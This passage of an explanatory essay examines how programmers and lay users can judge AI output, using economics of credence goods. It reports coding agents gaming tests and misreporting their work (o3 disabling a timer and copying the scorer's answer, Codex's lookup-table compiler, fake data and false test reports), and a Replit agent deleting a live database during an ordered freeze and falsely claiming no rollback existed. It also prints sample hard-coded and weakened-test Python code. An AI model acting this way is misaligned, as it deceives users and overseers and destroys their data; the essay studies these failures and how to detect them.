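# Expert and lay users as judges of AI output: coding assistants compared with medical, legal and financial ones

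## What a user needs in order to judge an assistant's work

AI assistants are programs, based on large language models, that answer questions and carry out tasks requested in ordinary language. Programmers use them to write and repair software, and a much wider public asks them about symptoms, leases, tax and savings. The companies that develop them test each model before release, and afterwards also learn from users' complaints, ratings, corrections and cancelled subscriptions. How much a company can learn this way depends on how well its users can tell good work from bad, which varies widely.

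Suppose a programmer's web shop crashes whenever a customer removes the last item from the basket. She describes the crash to a coding assistant, an AI tool that writes or changes software on request, and a minute later it replies that it has fixed the bug. A man who has had a headache for three days describes it to a chatbot, which replies that the cause is most likely tension and that he need not worry. Both replies are fluent and confident, and neither reader can tell from the wording whether the reply is right.

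The programmer can put an item in the basket, remove it, and see what happens. She can read the lines the assistant changed, run the project's tests, try a few awkward cases (two items, a discount code), and restore the old version if she dislikes the result. This takes her minutes, and she can do it before any customer uses the new code. The man with the headache can wait to see if the pain goes away, but he will learn little if it does, because most headaches go away whatever the advice. If it was an early sign of something serious, he may find out too late to do much about it. He can ask a second chatbot, but he can't judge its answer any better than the first. A doctor's examination would come much closer to settling the question, but he was hoping to avoid one.

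The programmer is a domain-expert user, meaning she has training in the field the assistant is working in, while the man is a lay user, who lacks that training. Both terms depend on the question as well as the person, so the programmer is a lay user when she asks about her own headache.

### How a score can teach a model to fake success

An assistant can be wrong, and it can also produce output that looks as if it had done the task when it had not. The second failure is faked success, whether or not the model intended to deceive, and it happens partly because of how developers train models.

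Developers teach models software work largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from tests, which are small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen Team, which develops the Chinese company Alibaba's models, describes how the team makes such tasks in bulk. The team takes a repair that a project on the code-sharing site GitHub has already accepted, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and returns the software to its broken state. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass once the fix is in. The model then gets the broken version and a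 description of the problem, and is rewarded if the tests pass at the end.

A test score of this kind depends only on the final state of the code, so a trick that passes scores as high as a real fix. Suppose a model must write a function that calculates postage, and the tests check that a 2 kg parcel costs £5 and a 10 kg parcel costs £12. The model can write the general rule, but it can also pass with code that returns 5 when the weight is 2, 12 when the weight is 10, and nothing sensible for a 3 kg parcel. Special-casing means writing code that returns the answers particular tests expect instead of solving the general problem. The best-documented early case is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Special-casing is one form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the developers wanted it to capture.

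*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published by the testing organisation METR in June 2025, describes a more elaborate case, in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The scoring program would time the routine and compare its result with a known correct answer. The routine that o3 wrote searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled the step that let the scorer measure the real running time, so it appeared both correct and almost infinitely fast. METR's staff then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

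That was a 2025 model, and later models still do this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects newer cases. In one from June 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor used a model to audit 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 Max attempted software tasks from a standard benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as ones in which Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one.

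Reward hacking and faked success overlap but are not the same. A model that cheats the score by retrieving a solution may still hand over working code, which might satisfy a user who only wanted the bug fixed. A model can also fake success when nobody is keeping score, for instance by making up the figures in a sales summary after it failed to open the file.

The user sees less of the work when the assistant is a coding agent, a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands by itself, sometimes for hours, and then sends a summary of what it did. The summary is an unfaithful report if it contains a claim that the agent's own records contradict or do not support, such as "All tests pass" when the log shows that no test ran. A programmer can, however, open the log and check.

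The same problem occurs outside software and reinforcement learning. Rogero describes 2018 work by Zech and colleagues on models trained on example scans to identify pneumonia. The models had partly learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A patient looking at one of the results would have seen the model's conclusion but not what it was based on.

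### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when the buyer can learn their quality. Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before purchase, but they have to consume experience goods, such as wine, to judge them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them.

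The term has since acquired two narrower senses, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes. In the first, buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it, as with tuna labelled dolphin-friendly. In the second, which the paper adopts, buyers experience the result but do not know what they needed in the first place. Car repair is the usual example. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) notes that the customer can typically judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. A driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new gearbox.

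The distinction also applies to assistants. A chatbot that calls a dangerous headache harmless has undertreated, in the economists' term, and the patient may eventually find out. A chatbot that sends everyone with a headache to the emergency department has overtreated. This error is easy to overlook because a patient who comes home with a clean scan will probably feel relieved and may be grateful for the caution.

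Whether something is a credence good also depends on the buyer. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note that a customer who can perform the diagnosis himself, such as a patient with a medical education, may face no credence problem at all. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors may avoid surgery for reasons other than being hard to fool, so the figure is only suggestive. The buyer's expertise also explains why Dulleck and colleagues can list the provision of software programs, alongside medical treatment, as a prime example of a credence good, because they have in mind a customer who pays for a program rather than someone who could have written it.

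For a programmer, a code fix is close to a search good, because they can read it and run it before accepting it. Some flaws, such as a security hole or a slow memory leak, may still show up months later or never. For a shop owner with no programming training, the same fix is an experience good with respect to the crash, since they can see whether it stops once they use the software. It is a credence good in every other respect, since they can't judge the rest even after using it.

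A diagnosis is a credence good for nearly every patient, meaning that the patient can't judge its quality even after receiving it. A client can read every word of a contract clause before signing but can't tell from the text whether a court would enforce it, and most clauses never come before a court. A lawyer can compare the clause with the statute and earlier cases on the day it is drafted.

A single outcome is weak evidence about an investment tip, even though the outcome is a number and the tip may therefore look like the easiest of the four to judge. A reckless tip can make money in a rising market, and a sensible one can lose it. Investment advice is a credence good, so a saver can't judge it by last year's return the way a drinker can judge a wine by tasting it.

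*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) applies this framework to medical, legal and financial advice from language models. Erlei writes that when consumers rely on a model as a primary source, it becomes an expert whose expertise they cannot adequately evaluate. He ran experiments in small markets of four experts and four consumers. Each consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and did not know which. The expert did know, and chose between an expensive treatment that cured either problem and a cheap one that cured only the small problem. When experts were not liable for failure, people were generally less willing to approach a model than a human expert.

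The one exception was models that had data from earlier human markets, in a version where buyers could verify which treatment they had received. These models set more sensible prices and attracted more customers, but then undertreated them on a large scale. Each market ran for a single round, so customers could not go elsewhere next time. Still, the result suggests that buyers who cannot see quality go by what they can see, which here was the price.

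### Five links from a fault to a corrected model

User feedback is anything users do that a developer can use to judge quality, including complaints, ratings, rejected output, cancelled subscriptions and pushback (messages that object to or correct what the assistant did). For developers to find and correct a fault in a model through user feedback, five conditions must hold.

1. The user has a standard, some idea of a good result that does not come from the assistant.
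2. The user can afford the check. The time, skill and money it takes to find out whether an output is good make up the checking cost.
3. The user notices the fault while there is still time to do something about it. The share of faulty outputs that users recognise as faulty is the detection rate.
4. The user tells the developer, or leaves.
5. The developer can tell the report from noise and act on it, by changing the model or the product around it.

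The following sections cover the links in this order, first for coding and then for medicine, law and finance. They end with how useful complaints and ratings are to a developer.

The first link does not always hold, because a user can want a result without being able to recognise it. The Qwen Team calls users the most faithful verifiers of a coding agent's work, largely because the intention is theirs, but also concedes that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes a gap. Our programmer finds counterexamples easily, for instance when somebody posts a 3 kg parcel. The man with the headache has an equally clear intention, which is not to be ill, but he may never meet a counterexample.

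Software also varies a good deal in how hard it is to check. METR found that when o3's code did not work, a person could generally tell by glancing at it or using the program for a few minutes. But it found that telling a clever optimisation from a brittle hack often takes specific domain knowledge. A web developer who asks for a graphics-processor routine is therefore partly a lay user.

Early evidence suggests that lay users may struggle to notice errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews experiments on how people treat false output. In one, participants found a language-model search tool more satisfying than the alternative even when their decisions were less accurate. In another, users thought answers with explanations were better, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on incorrect responses. Direct studies of consumers using real companies'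 advisors remain rare, according to the review, so most of this evidence comes from related tasks. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, satisfied users will give good ratings to wrong answers, which is worse for developers than getting no feedback.

Developers can still learn of a fault that very few users detect, because popular assistants have so many users. Suppose a model gives the same bad answer a million times, one user in a thousand recognises it, and one in a hundred of those reports it. The developer gets ten messages. If they describe a crash and list the steps that cause it, an engineer can reproduce the fault that afternoon, and ten messages are plenty. If they say that advice about a headache seemed wrong, they are hard to pick out from unfounded complaints, which would number ten thousand if a hundred million sound answers each had a one in ten thousand chance of drawing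 one. If no user can recognise the fault, the developer gets no messages about it, however many people use the assistant.

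## Why the users of coding assistants were programmers

The first coding assistant to reach a large public was GitHub Copilot, which GitHub released to a small group of testers on 29 June 2021. It was an add-on to code editors, the programs in which programmers write code. On the launch page, *Your AI pair programmer*, GitHub promised suggestions for whole lines or functions inside the editor. While a programmer typed, Copilot displayed in grey text its guess at what came next. She could press Tab to accept the guess or keep typing to dismiss it.

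GitHub Copilot showed each suggestion to a programmer who was already trying to write the same few lines. GitHub could count how often programmers accepted suggestions, but this was a rough measure of quality, because a programmer who presses Tab to accept one has only judged that the lines look right.

People who could not program had little use for Copilot. It would have given them a fragment of code, and to use it they would have had to write the rest of the program, install the tools needed to run it, and run it. Anyone able to do all that could also check the fragment. But anyone who can read a chatbot's advice about a headache can act on it.

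Four years later OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, started in much the same way. It was released in April 2025 as a command-line tool, so users typed instructions into a text window. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage written mostly by OpenAI staff, describes software as a field where AI output is useful, economically important and "comparatively easy to verify".

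Employers also had a reason to pay, because programmers' time is expensive. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported at Copilot's launch that GitHub planned a paid version if the trial went well. Most use is still at work. In June 2026, 17.3% of the people using OpenAI's products through a company account had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts. Within companies, mainly technical staff used it. Johnston and colleagues found that the average engineer got 26.8% of their AI output (measured in tokens, the units of text that models produce) from Codex, compared with 1.9% for the average legal worker.

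The companies' own engineers also used the assistants. On the day Copilot launched, Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, wrote that hundreds of developers inside the company were already using it every day. By June 2026, almost all OpenAI staff used Codex each week, and it produced 99.8% of the output they got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. An engineer there who finds a fault can take the log to a colleague who can fix it, possibly before any customer encounters it.

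Johnston and colleagues point out, though, that OpenAI's workers don't represent the typical organisation, because they know the newest models well and face no limits on use. They may also have learned to phrase requests in ways that suit the model, and so miss faults that an outsider would quickly find. An AI company gets much less help from its staff in judging output in medicine, where its engineers are lay users.

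### What programmers had besides training

Most professional programmers work on software that already has tests. They are also responsible for the assistant's code once they add it to their company's product. The change carries the programmer's name, and she may get a call at night if it fails. She usually learns of a mistake soon, from an error message that points to the line, whereas a patient may never connect a late diagnosis with the chatbot's advice.

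Programmers also had public places to complain. Many software projects keep an issue tracker, an open list where users report faults and the steps that cause them. Friedman announced Copilot on Hacker News, a forum where programmers discuss new tools, often harshly. Some programmers publish their sessions with coding agents, whereas few patients would post their symptoms and a chatbot's replies under their own names. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 coding sessions from public code repositories.

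Not every programmer has all of these, and someone writing a game at the weekend may have none. A person without training can have several, as the Replit case below illustrates.

### Who builds software with AI now

In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for describing the software you want in ordinary language and accepting the AI's code with little inspection. Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025, and people now also use it for much of what they do with AI and software. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) separates professionals, who use coding agents in their editors and terminals, from non-programmers, who build whole applications by chatting with services such as Bolt and Replit.

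Nobody seems to have a good count of the people who use coding assistants but aren't programmers. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI coding tools or planned to, but the survey covers developers, so it can't show how many other people use them. Replit says that more than 50 million people build on its service. In Platformer's *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, spoke at length about opening software to people who can't code, but he gave no figure for their share.

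OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, from June 2026, put Codex at more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% of them, or roughly a million people, were knowledge workers, meaning people who use it for reports, spreadsheets and similar work. Their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* puts personal users at a little over 5%. OpenAI also reported that the number of non-developers using Codex through personal accounts had grown 137-fold since August 2025, which mostly reflects how few there were at the start.

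These figures are based on what people do with Codex, not on what they know. An automated classifier labels each request, and each user gets their most frequent label. A florist who spends a month building an ordering app would therefore count as a developer, and an engineer who mostly drafts memos would not. In a small sample, the classifier agreed with job titles more than 90% of the time for engineers and sales staff, but the sample came from OpenAI employees, so it would have missed people like the florist.

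Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and inferred the user's job from clues such as file names and vocabulary, which worked in about 70% of sessions. Software jobs were still the largest group. Outside software, management, sales and legal jobs grew fastest.

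In sessions that produced code, people in other occupations reached what Anthropic calls verified success 29% of the time, against 34% for software workers. The small gap may not mean that training no longer matters much, because the measure depends partly on the user. A session can count as a verified success because tests passed, or because the user confirmed in the chat that the result was right. Managers scored highest, and Anthropic suggests that they may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. Anthropic also can't see what happened to the code afterwards.

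Expertise in the task made a larger difference than occupation. Sessions with users who seemed to be novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it with no code written 19% of the time, while everyone else did so 5% to 7% of the time. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles the books, and catches the case it gets wrong. She can judge the script's figures, though she is still a lay user when it comes to its code.

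In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software with AI, split evenly between non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups largely agreed that the code was useful but could look right while hiding deeper problems. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, while the only people who said they never checked it were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to ask the AI to try again instead of looking for the fault, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code.

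These are self-reports from a small online panel, and a quarter of the people whom the researchers could match to an earlier questionnaire had described their experience differently four weeks before. Still, people who coded more hours a week without AI checked more often, which helps to explain the pattern. Once the researchers allowed for those hours and for experience with the tools, the group labels did not predict how often people checked. Nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI, so they weren't getting the practice that seems to go with checking.

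Some lay builders still manage well. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who built a Romanian-language app for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, had Google's tool build the app, tested it, and got its bugs corrected without expert help. She could test the app against her own knowledge of how school trips worked.

### The Replit deletion

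Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur and investor, co-founded and ran EchoSign, an electronic-signature company, according to CXOTalk's *Jason Lemkin, SaaStr*. He then started SaaStr, a community for founders of business-software companies. He knew better than most customers what a business application should do. Fortune (2025) called him a software engineer, but on SaaStr's site he describes himself as a non-developer without a traditional engineering background.

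In July 2025 he spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent, and posted about it daily. At first he loved it. After about a week he caught a clear case of faked success. He wrote that the agent had been covering up bugs all day with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a test result, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

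Then the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when he had ordered it to change nothing. When he questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion but claimed that he could not restore the data because every earlier version was gone. He found out that this was false when a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, restored the data.

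The account of what the agent wrote relies on Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Masad publicly acknowledged the deletion itself and called it unacceptable.

Without reading code, Lemkin could see that records were missing, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, and that it kept making changes after he had told it to stop. He had not seen that Replit apps at the time used a single database for both testing and live data. This made the deletion possible, because a mistake during testing could destroy real records. In its review, SaaStr admitted that the team had never imagined the two databases would be the same. A professional programmer would probably have asked about this on the first day, because keeping them apart is standard practice.

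The false claim about the rollback was different, because he needed no training to check it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. But he seems to have believed the agent at first, and later told Fortune that he should have challenged it.

Lemkin's complaint was unusually effective. Within days Masad promised to separate the two databases, and Replit's current documentation describes them as separate. This change to the product around the model protects customers even if the agent keeps ignoring instructions. But Lemkin had advantages that most lay users lack. He had a large following and a loss that anyone could understand, and by SaaStr's account the story drew millions of views. Every Replit app with the same arrangement carried the same risk, but customers whose data survived had no loss to complain about.

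### Broken, insecure, or due to fail later

Lay users can often see that an app is broken, because it fails to do something they asked for, but they usually can't see that it is insecure. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a website where customers log in and look at their orders. She logs in, finds her test order, and is satisfied. The site may still send any customer's order to anyone who changes the order number in the web address, but she has no reason to try that. An app that will fail later can also seem to work well now. According to SaaStr's review, applications that run well for hundreds of users often collapse at thousands.

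Lay users can miss even visible faults. Fawzy and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people without formal training often could not reliably detect errors in AI-written code, even after an explicit warning. Lemkin had a similar problem with the feature meant to match company founders with executives. He writes in SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* that when it seemed to work, he couldn't trust that it really did. A bad match between two strangers looks much like a good one, so the feature is closer to a credence good than the web shop that crashed.

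He went on to build more than ten apps that customers use, and practice clearly taught him to test. He estimates that a serious app takes about a month, with 60% of that spent on testing. He didn't learn security through practice in the same way. He warns that agents take shortcuts on security without telling the user, and that a user who doesn't understand security won't know which ones. He advises having an experienced developer review everything once the app is live.

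*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports a security scan that found weaknesses in several of seven early vibe-coded products. The sample is small, and a scanner's warning does not prove that an attacker could get in. But *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) notes that many of the people now putting such applications into real use have limited engineering expertise, so often nobody with the skill to follow up a warning will be checking.

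Masad thinks this problem is going away. He told Platformer that AI could solve any problem it could create, and that agents are close to being better than people at writing secure software and scanning it for flaws. He has an interest in saying so, but he may well be right. Lovable, another app builder, already offers a scan that finds security problems and can fix them automatically. Lay users would then get safer software without understanding it any better, and the company would learn about the flaws from a scanner it could have run without those users.

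## How a programmer finds out that success was faked

A programmer could find many of the faults that lay builders overlook in a minute or two. Suppose a travel company's customers type dates as "5 March 2026", while its database needs them as 2026-03-05. A programmer asks a coding agent for a function, a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result, to do the conversion. The project already has three tests for it, in the programming language Python:

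```python
def test_march():    assert to_iso("5 March 2026") == "2026-03-05"
def test_december(): assert to_iso("31 December 1999") == "1999-12-31"
def test_leap_day(): assert to_iso("29 February 2024") == "2024-02-29"
```

Each test fails unless the two sides of the double equals sign match. The agent replies that the function works and all tests pass. The tests do pass, because the agent wrote this:

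```python
def to_iso(text):
    answers = {
        "5 March 2026": "2026-03-05",
        "31 December 1999": "1999-12-31",
        "29 February 2024": "2024-02-29",
    }
    return answers.get(text, "1970-01-01")
```

The function looks up the customer's text in a list of three answers and returns 1 January 1970 for anything else. A real solution is shorter. It reads the day, month and year from any valid date in that format and writes them in the new order:

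```python
from datetime import datetime

def to_iso(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text, "%d %B %Y").date().isoformat()
```

### Five ways to catch the fake date function

The programmer can start by reading the diff, a list of the lines that an edit added or removed. Most projects use version control software, which records every edit and can display its diff. This diff is a few lines long, and three of them contain the exact dates from the tests, so she will probably spot the trick at once. She might miss it if the agent had instead put the answers in a separate file called `date_cache`, or written the function to copy them from the test file. A programmer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) described reading AI-written code first and running it only if it seemed reliable.

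She can also try a fourth date. `to_iso("14 July 2025")` returns `"1970-01-01"`, which she can see is wrong without reading any code. But if the agent had written working code for only the three months in the tests, 1 March 2020 would come out right, and she would need a date in another month to expose the fault. She can also try an impossible date such as "31 February 2026", because the real function stops with an error while the fake one still returns `"1970-01-01"`. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the agent cheated. The real function above also fails on "14th July 2025", because nobody planned for "14th".

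Suppose instead that the agent had left the function broken and changed a test:

```python
def test_march():    assert to_iso("5 March 2026") is not None
```

A coding agent can fake success by editing a test so that it passes if the function returns anything at all. The programmer can notice the edit without reading it, because she only asked for a new function and the list of changed files includes the test file. She can then restore the old tests and run them again. Agents sometimes have a good reason to edit a test, such as a mistake in it, so she still has to decide whether the edit was justified.

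Running the whole website also exposes the fake. She books a trip for 14 July and the booking page displays 1 January 1970, which any customer would notice. If the function had returned today's date instead, the page would look more plausible. Running the website can also show that the agent wrote a correct `to_iso` but never connected it to the booking form, a fault that the function's own tests can't catch.

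If she does none of this, she will learn of the fault from customers. The company emails a reminder a week before each departure, but a trip dated 1970 never triggers one, and eventually travellers call to ask why they heard nothing. By then the database may hold months of wrong dates, and if the website didn't keep what the customers typed, nobody can work out the right ones. The programmer may also have forgotten which session produced the function, so the company that makes the agent may never hear about the fault.

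### Types of faked success and the cheapest check for each

| Type of fake | Example | Cheapest check that exposes it | Does the check need expertise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers | The function knows only the dates in the tests | Try an input that is not in the tests | Little, if the user knows the right answer |
| Edited or deleted tests | A test now accepts any result | Look for test files among the changed files, restore them and run them | Some |
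| Stand-in component that always reports success | The payment step returns "paid" without contacting the bank | Make one small real payment and look at the bank account | No |
| Hidden error | A booking fails to save, but the customer sees a confirmation | Enter something that must fail and see whether the program complains | Little for a wrong input, more for a broken connection |
| Claim that tests were run | "All tests pass", but the log contains no test run | Run the tests | Some, though often only one command |
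| Feature that is present but does nothing | A "remind me" box that changes no setting | Use the feature and look for its effect | No |
| Subtle security or timing fault | Two customers can both book the last seat | Specialist review, or a test that simulates many users | Yes |

Programmers routinely use stand-ins when they test software. A team that tests its online shop a hundred times a day doesn't want to charge a real card each time, so it replaces the payment step with code that always reports success. The stand-in becomes a fake when a coding agent leaves it in the finished shop.

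Hidden errors also resemble ordinary code:

```python
try:
    save(booking)
except Exception:
    pass
```

These lines tell the computer to save the booking and, if anything goes wrong, to ignore the problem and carry on. Programmers sometimes write this on purpose for steps that don't matter, such as loading a decorative picture. Here, a customer can receive a confirmation for a trip that the company has no record of.

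In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said they often met agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did. The rest can still rerun the tests, but they may find it harder to check a claim about something that leaves no trace in the code, such as whether the agent made a backup before changing the database.

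### Testing agents on cases they cannot see

The fourth date works as a check because the agent didn't know which date the programmer would try. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to much larger programs. The researchers gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification and visible tests that it could run as often as it liked. The researchers then ran tests the agent had never seen, which added no new requirements but combined features that the visible tests had checked one at a time.

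For each program, the researchers subtracted the share of hidden tests passed from the share of visible tests passed. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points. Nearly all the agents did extremely well on the visible tests, so a programmer who looked only at those results could hardly have told the good programs from the bad.

The most blatant fake was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose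 between versions used only the visible score, so it replaced the real compiler with the lookup table.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often the agent wrote parts that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it could combine two tables and could group results, but could not group results from combined tables. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which seems too broad, since an agent that does an incomplete job without cheating also produces a gap. But the gap is the right measure for a programmer who wants a working database, because it shows how far the passing tests overstate the program's quality.

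The gap tended to grow with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More capable models had smaller gaps. The models in the study date from early 2026 or before, so current ones would probably do better on the same tasks. But programmers also give current models larger tasks.

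Adding tests does not always solve the problem. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's grew by 25 points.

People can also overlook an entire kind of test. Under continuous human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler that passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. This one accepted programs that gave three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard collection checks that valid programs run correctly, so it could not detect this fault.

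### How well hidden tests, model judges and file checks work

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three automatic ways of catching reward hacking. The researchers gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each problem came in a folder with tests and the script that ran them, and the agents could read and change everything in it. The researchers withheld up to 30% of the tests for each problem and reviewed suspicious results by hand.

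Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, and three were partial solutions that used a shortcut, such as solving small cases properly and returning 0 for large ones. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Another three partial solutions, all by Anthropic's Claude Code, passed every visible and hidden test because the tests covered the problem poorly.

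The researchers also asked language models to judge from each problem and the finished code whether the agent had cheated. Among 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, the researchers had confirmed 12 hacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed two of these and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Both misses were on problems that had a faulty test. GPT-5 did not see the tests, so it took code that deliberately matched a wrong answer for a mistake.

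GPT-5's score may be too high, because the researchers did not review every submission by hand and could have missed hacks that none of their methods flagged. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with judges on larger projects. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 test with 517 recorded runs in which the newer GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of hacks.

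Checking for changed test files was the simplest method and the least useful here. It flagged six submissions on the ordinary problems, all from Google's Gemini CLI. In five, Gemini had deleted the tests after its program passed them, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had changed the script that ran the tests and removed the time limit, but its program also passed with the original script. The check can't catch hard-coded answers, because an agent can hard-code them without changing the tests.

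The tests strongly influenced how often agents cheated. In nine of the problems, the tests contradicted the description or accepted only one of several correct answers. Codex hard-coded answers in four of those nine (44%), compared with 0.7% of the other 145. Nine problems are a very small sample, but the difference is large. A programmer who finds hard-coded answers should therefore also check whether her tests require something impossible.

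### When checking is cheap and when it is not

The programmer already knows how to write 14 July 2025 in the new format, so trying the fake function once on that date is enough to reject it. Writing the real one takes more knowledge, such as which part of Python handles dates and how to describe the customer's format to it. Proving that a function is right for every date would be harder, but she rarely needs proof. She can also rerun her tests in seconds whenever the agent changes the code.

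Good tests for a large program take much more work. Zhao and colleagues had a finished, working version of every SpecBench program, which they used to confirm that their tests were fair. A programmer who asks an agent for a new compiler doesn't have a finished one to compare it with, and writing hundreds of thorough tests could take up much of the time she hoped to save.

Code changes also get harder to read as they grow. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 55% found it difficult to review large changes or changes across many files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Unfamiliar code is also harder to review, because the reviewer must learn what the surrounding program does before she can tell whether the change fits. The most demanding task in the survey was understanding and reviewing code that the respondent had not written, which 59% rated very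 or extremely demanding. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), and 38% said that AI-written code took more effort to review than a colleague's.

Almost-right code can take longer to fix than code that fails outright. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 66% of respondents to the 2025 survey had trouble with AI answers that were almost right, and 45.2% said debugging AI-written code took more time.

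Some faults appear only when many people use a program at once. Suppose the agent writes this for the booking page:

```python
if seats_left(trip) > 0:
    book(trip, customer)
```

The code works as long as one customer books at a time. If two customers click within the same fraction of a second, the program may check the seats for both before it books either, find one seat left each time, and sell that seat twice. The programmer may never see this by clicking through the page herself. She would need to know about this kind of fault or run a load test, which simulates many customers at once. Security flaws are similarly hard to notice. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it was secure.

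A check on one part of a program can even be misleading. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with *SpecBench*, agents tried to speed up 43 small routines for graphics processors. In 73.8% of the results, the routine ran faster when timed by itself, but the complete program that used it ran no faster or failed. Running the complete program was the only way to find this out.

### How often programmers review AI-written code

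Surveys suggest that most programmers look at AI-written code before they accept it, but that far fewer understand all of it. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported in Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (November 2026), 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before adding it to the product. But 58% said that they understood the intent and not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues found that 52% carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 56% inspected diffs, and 38% relied on automated tests. In Sonar's October 2025 survey, 48% always verified AI-written code before committing it (recording it as a finished change). The surveys asked different questions and relied on self-reports, so the gap between 82% and 48%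 is probably weak evidence of any change in habits. Programmers may also be less careful when little is at stake, as several of those interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* said about internal and experimental code. Sonar and CodeRabbit, the LeadDev survey's sponsor, sell tools for checking code and benefit if companies worry about review. Even so, Wu and colleagues, who are academics, found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. AI-written code made up 42% of the code that developers committed in Sonar's 2025 survey and 65% in its *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, in which 76% said that they could not verify it fast enough.

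## Experiments in which programmers misjudged code or tools

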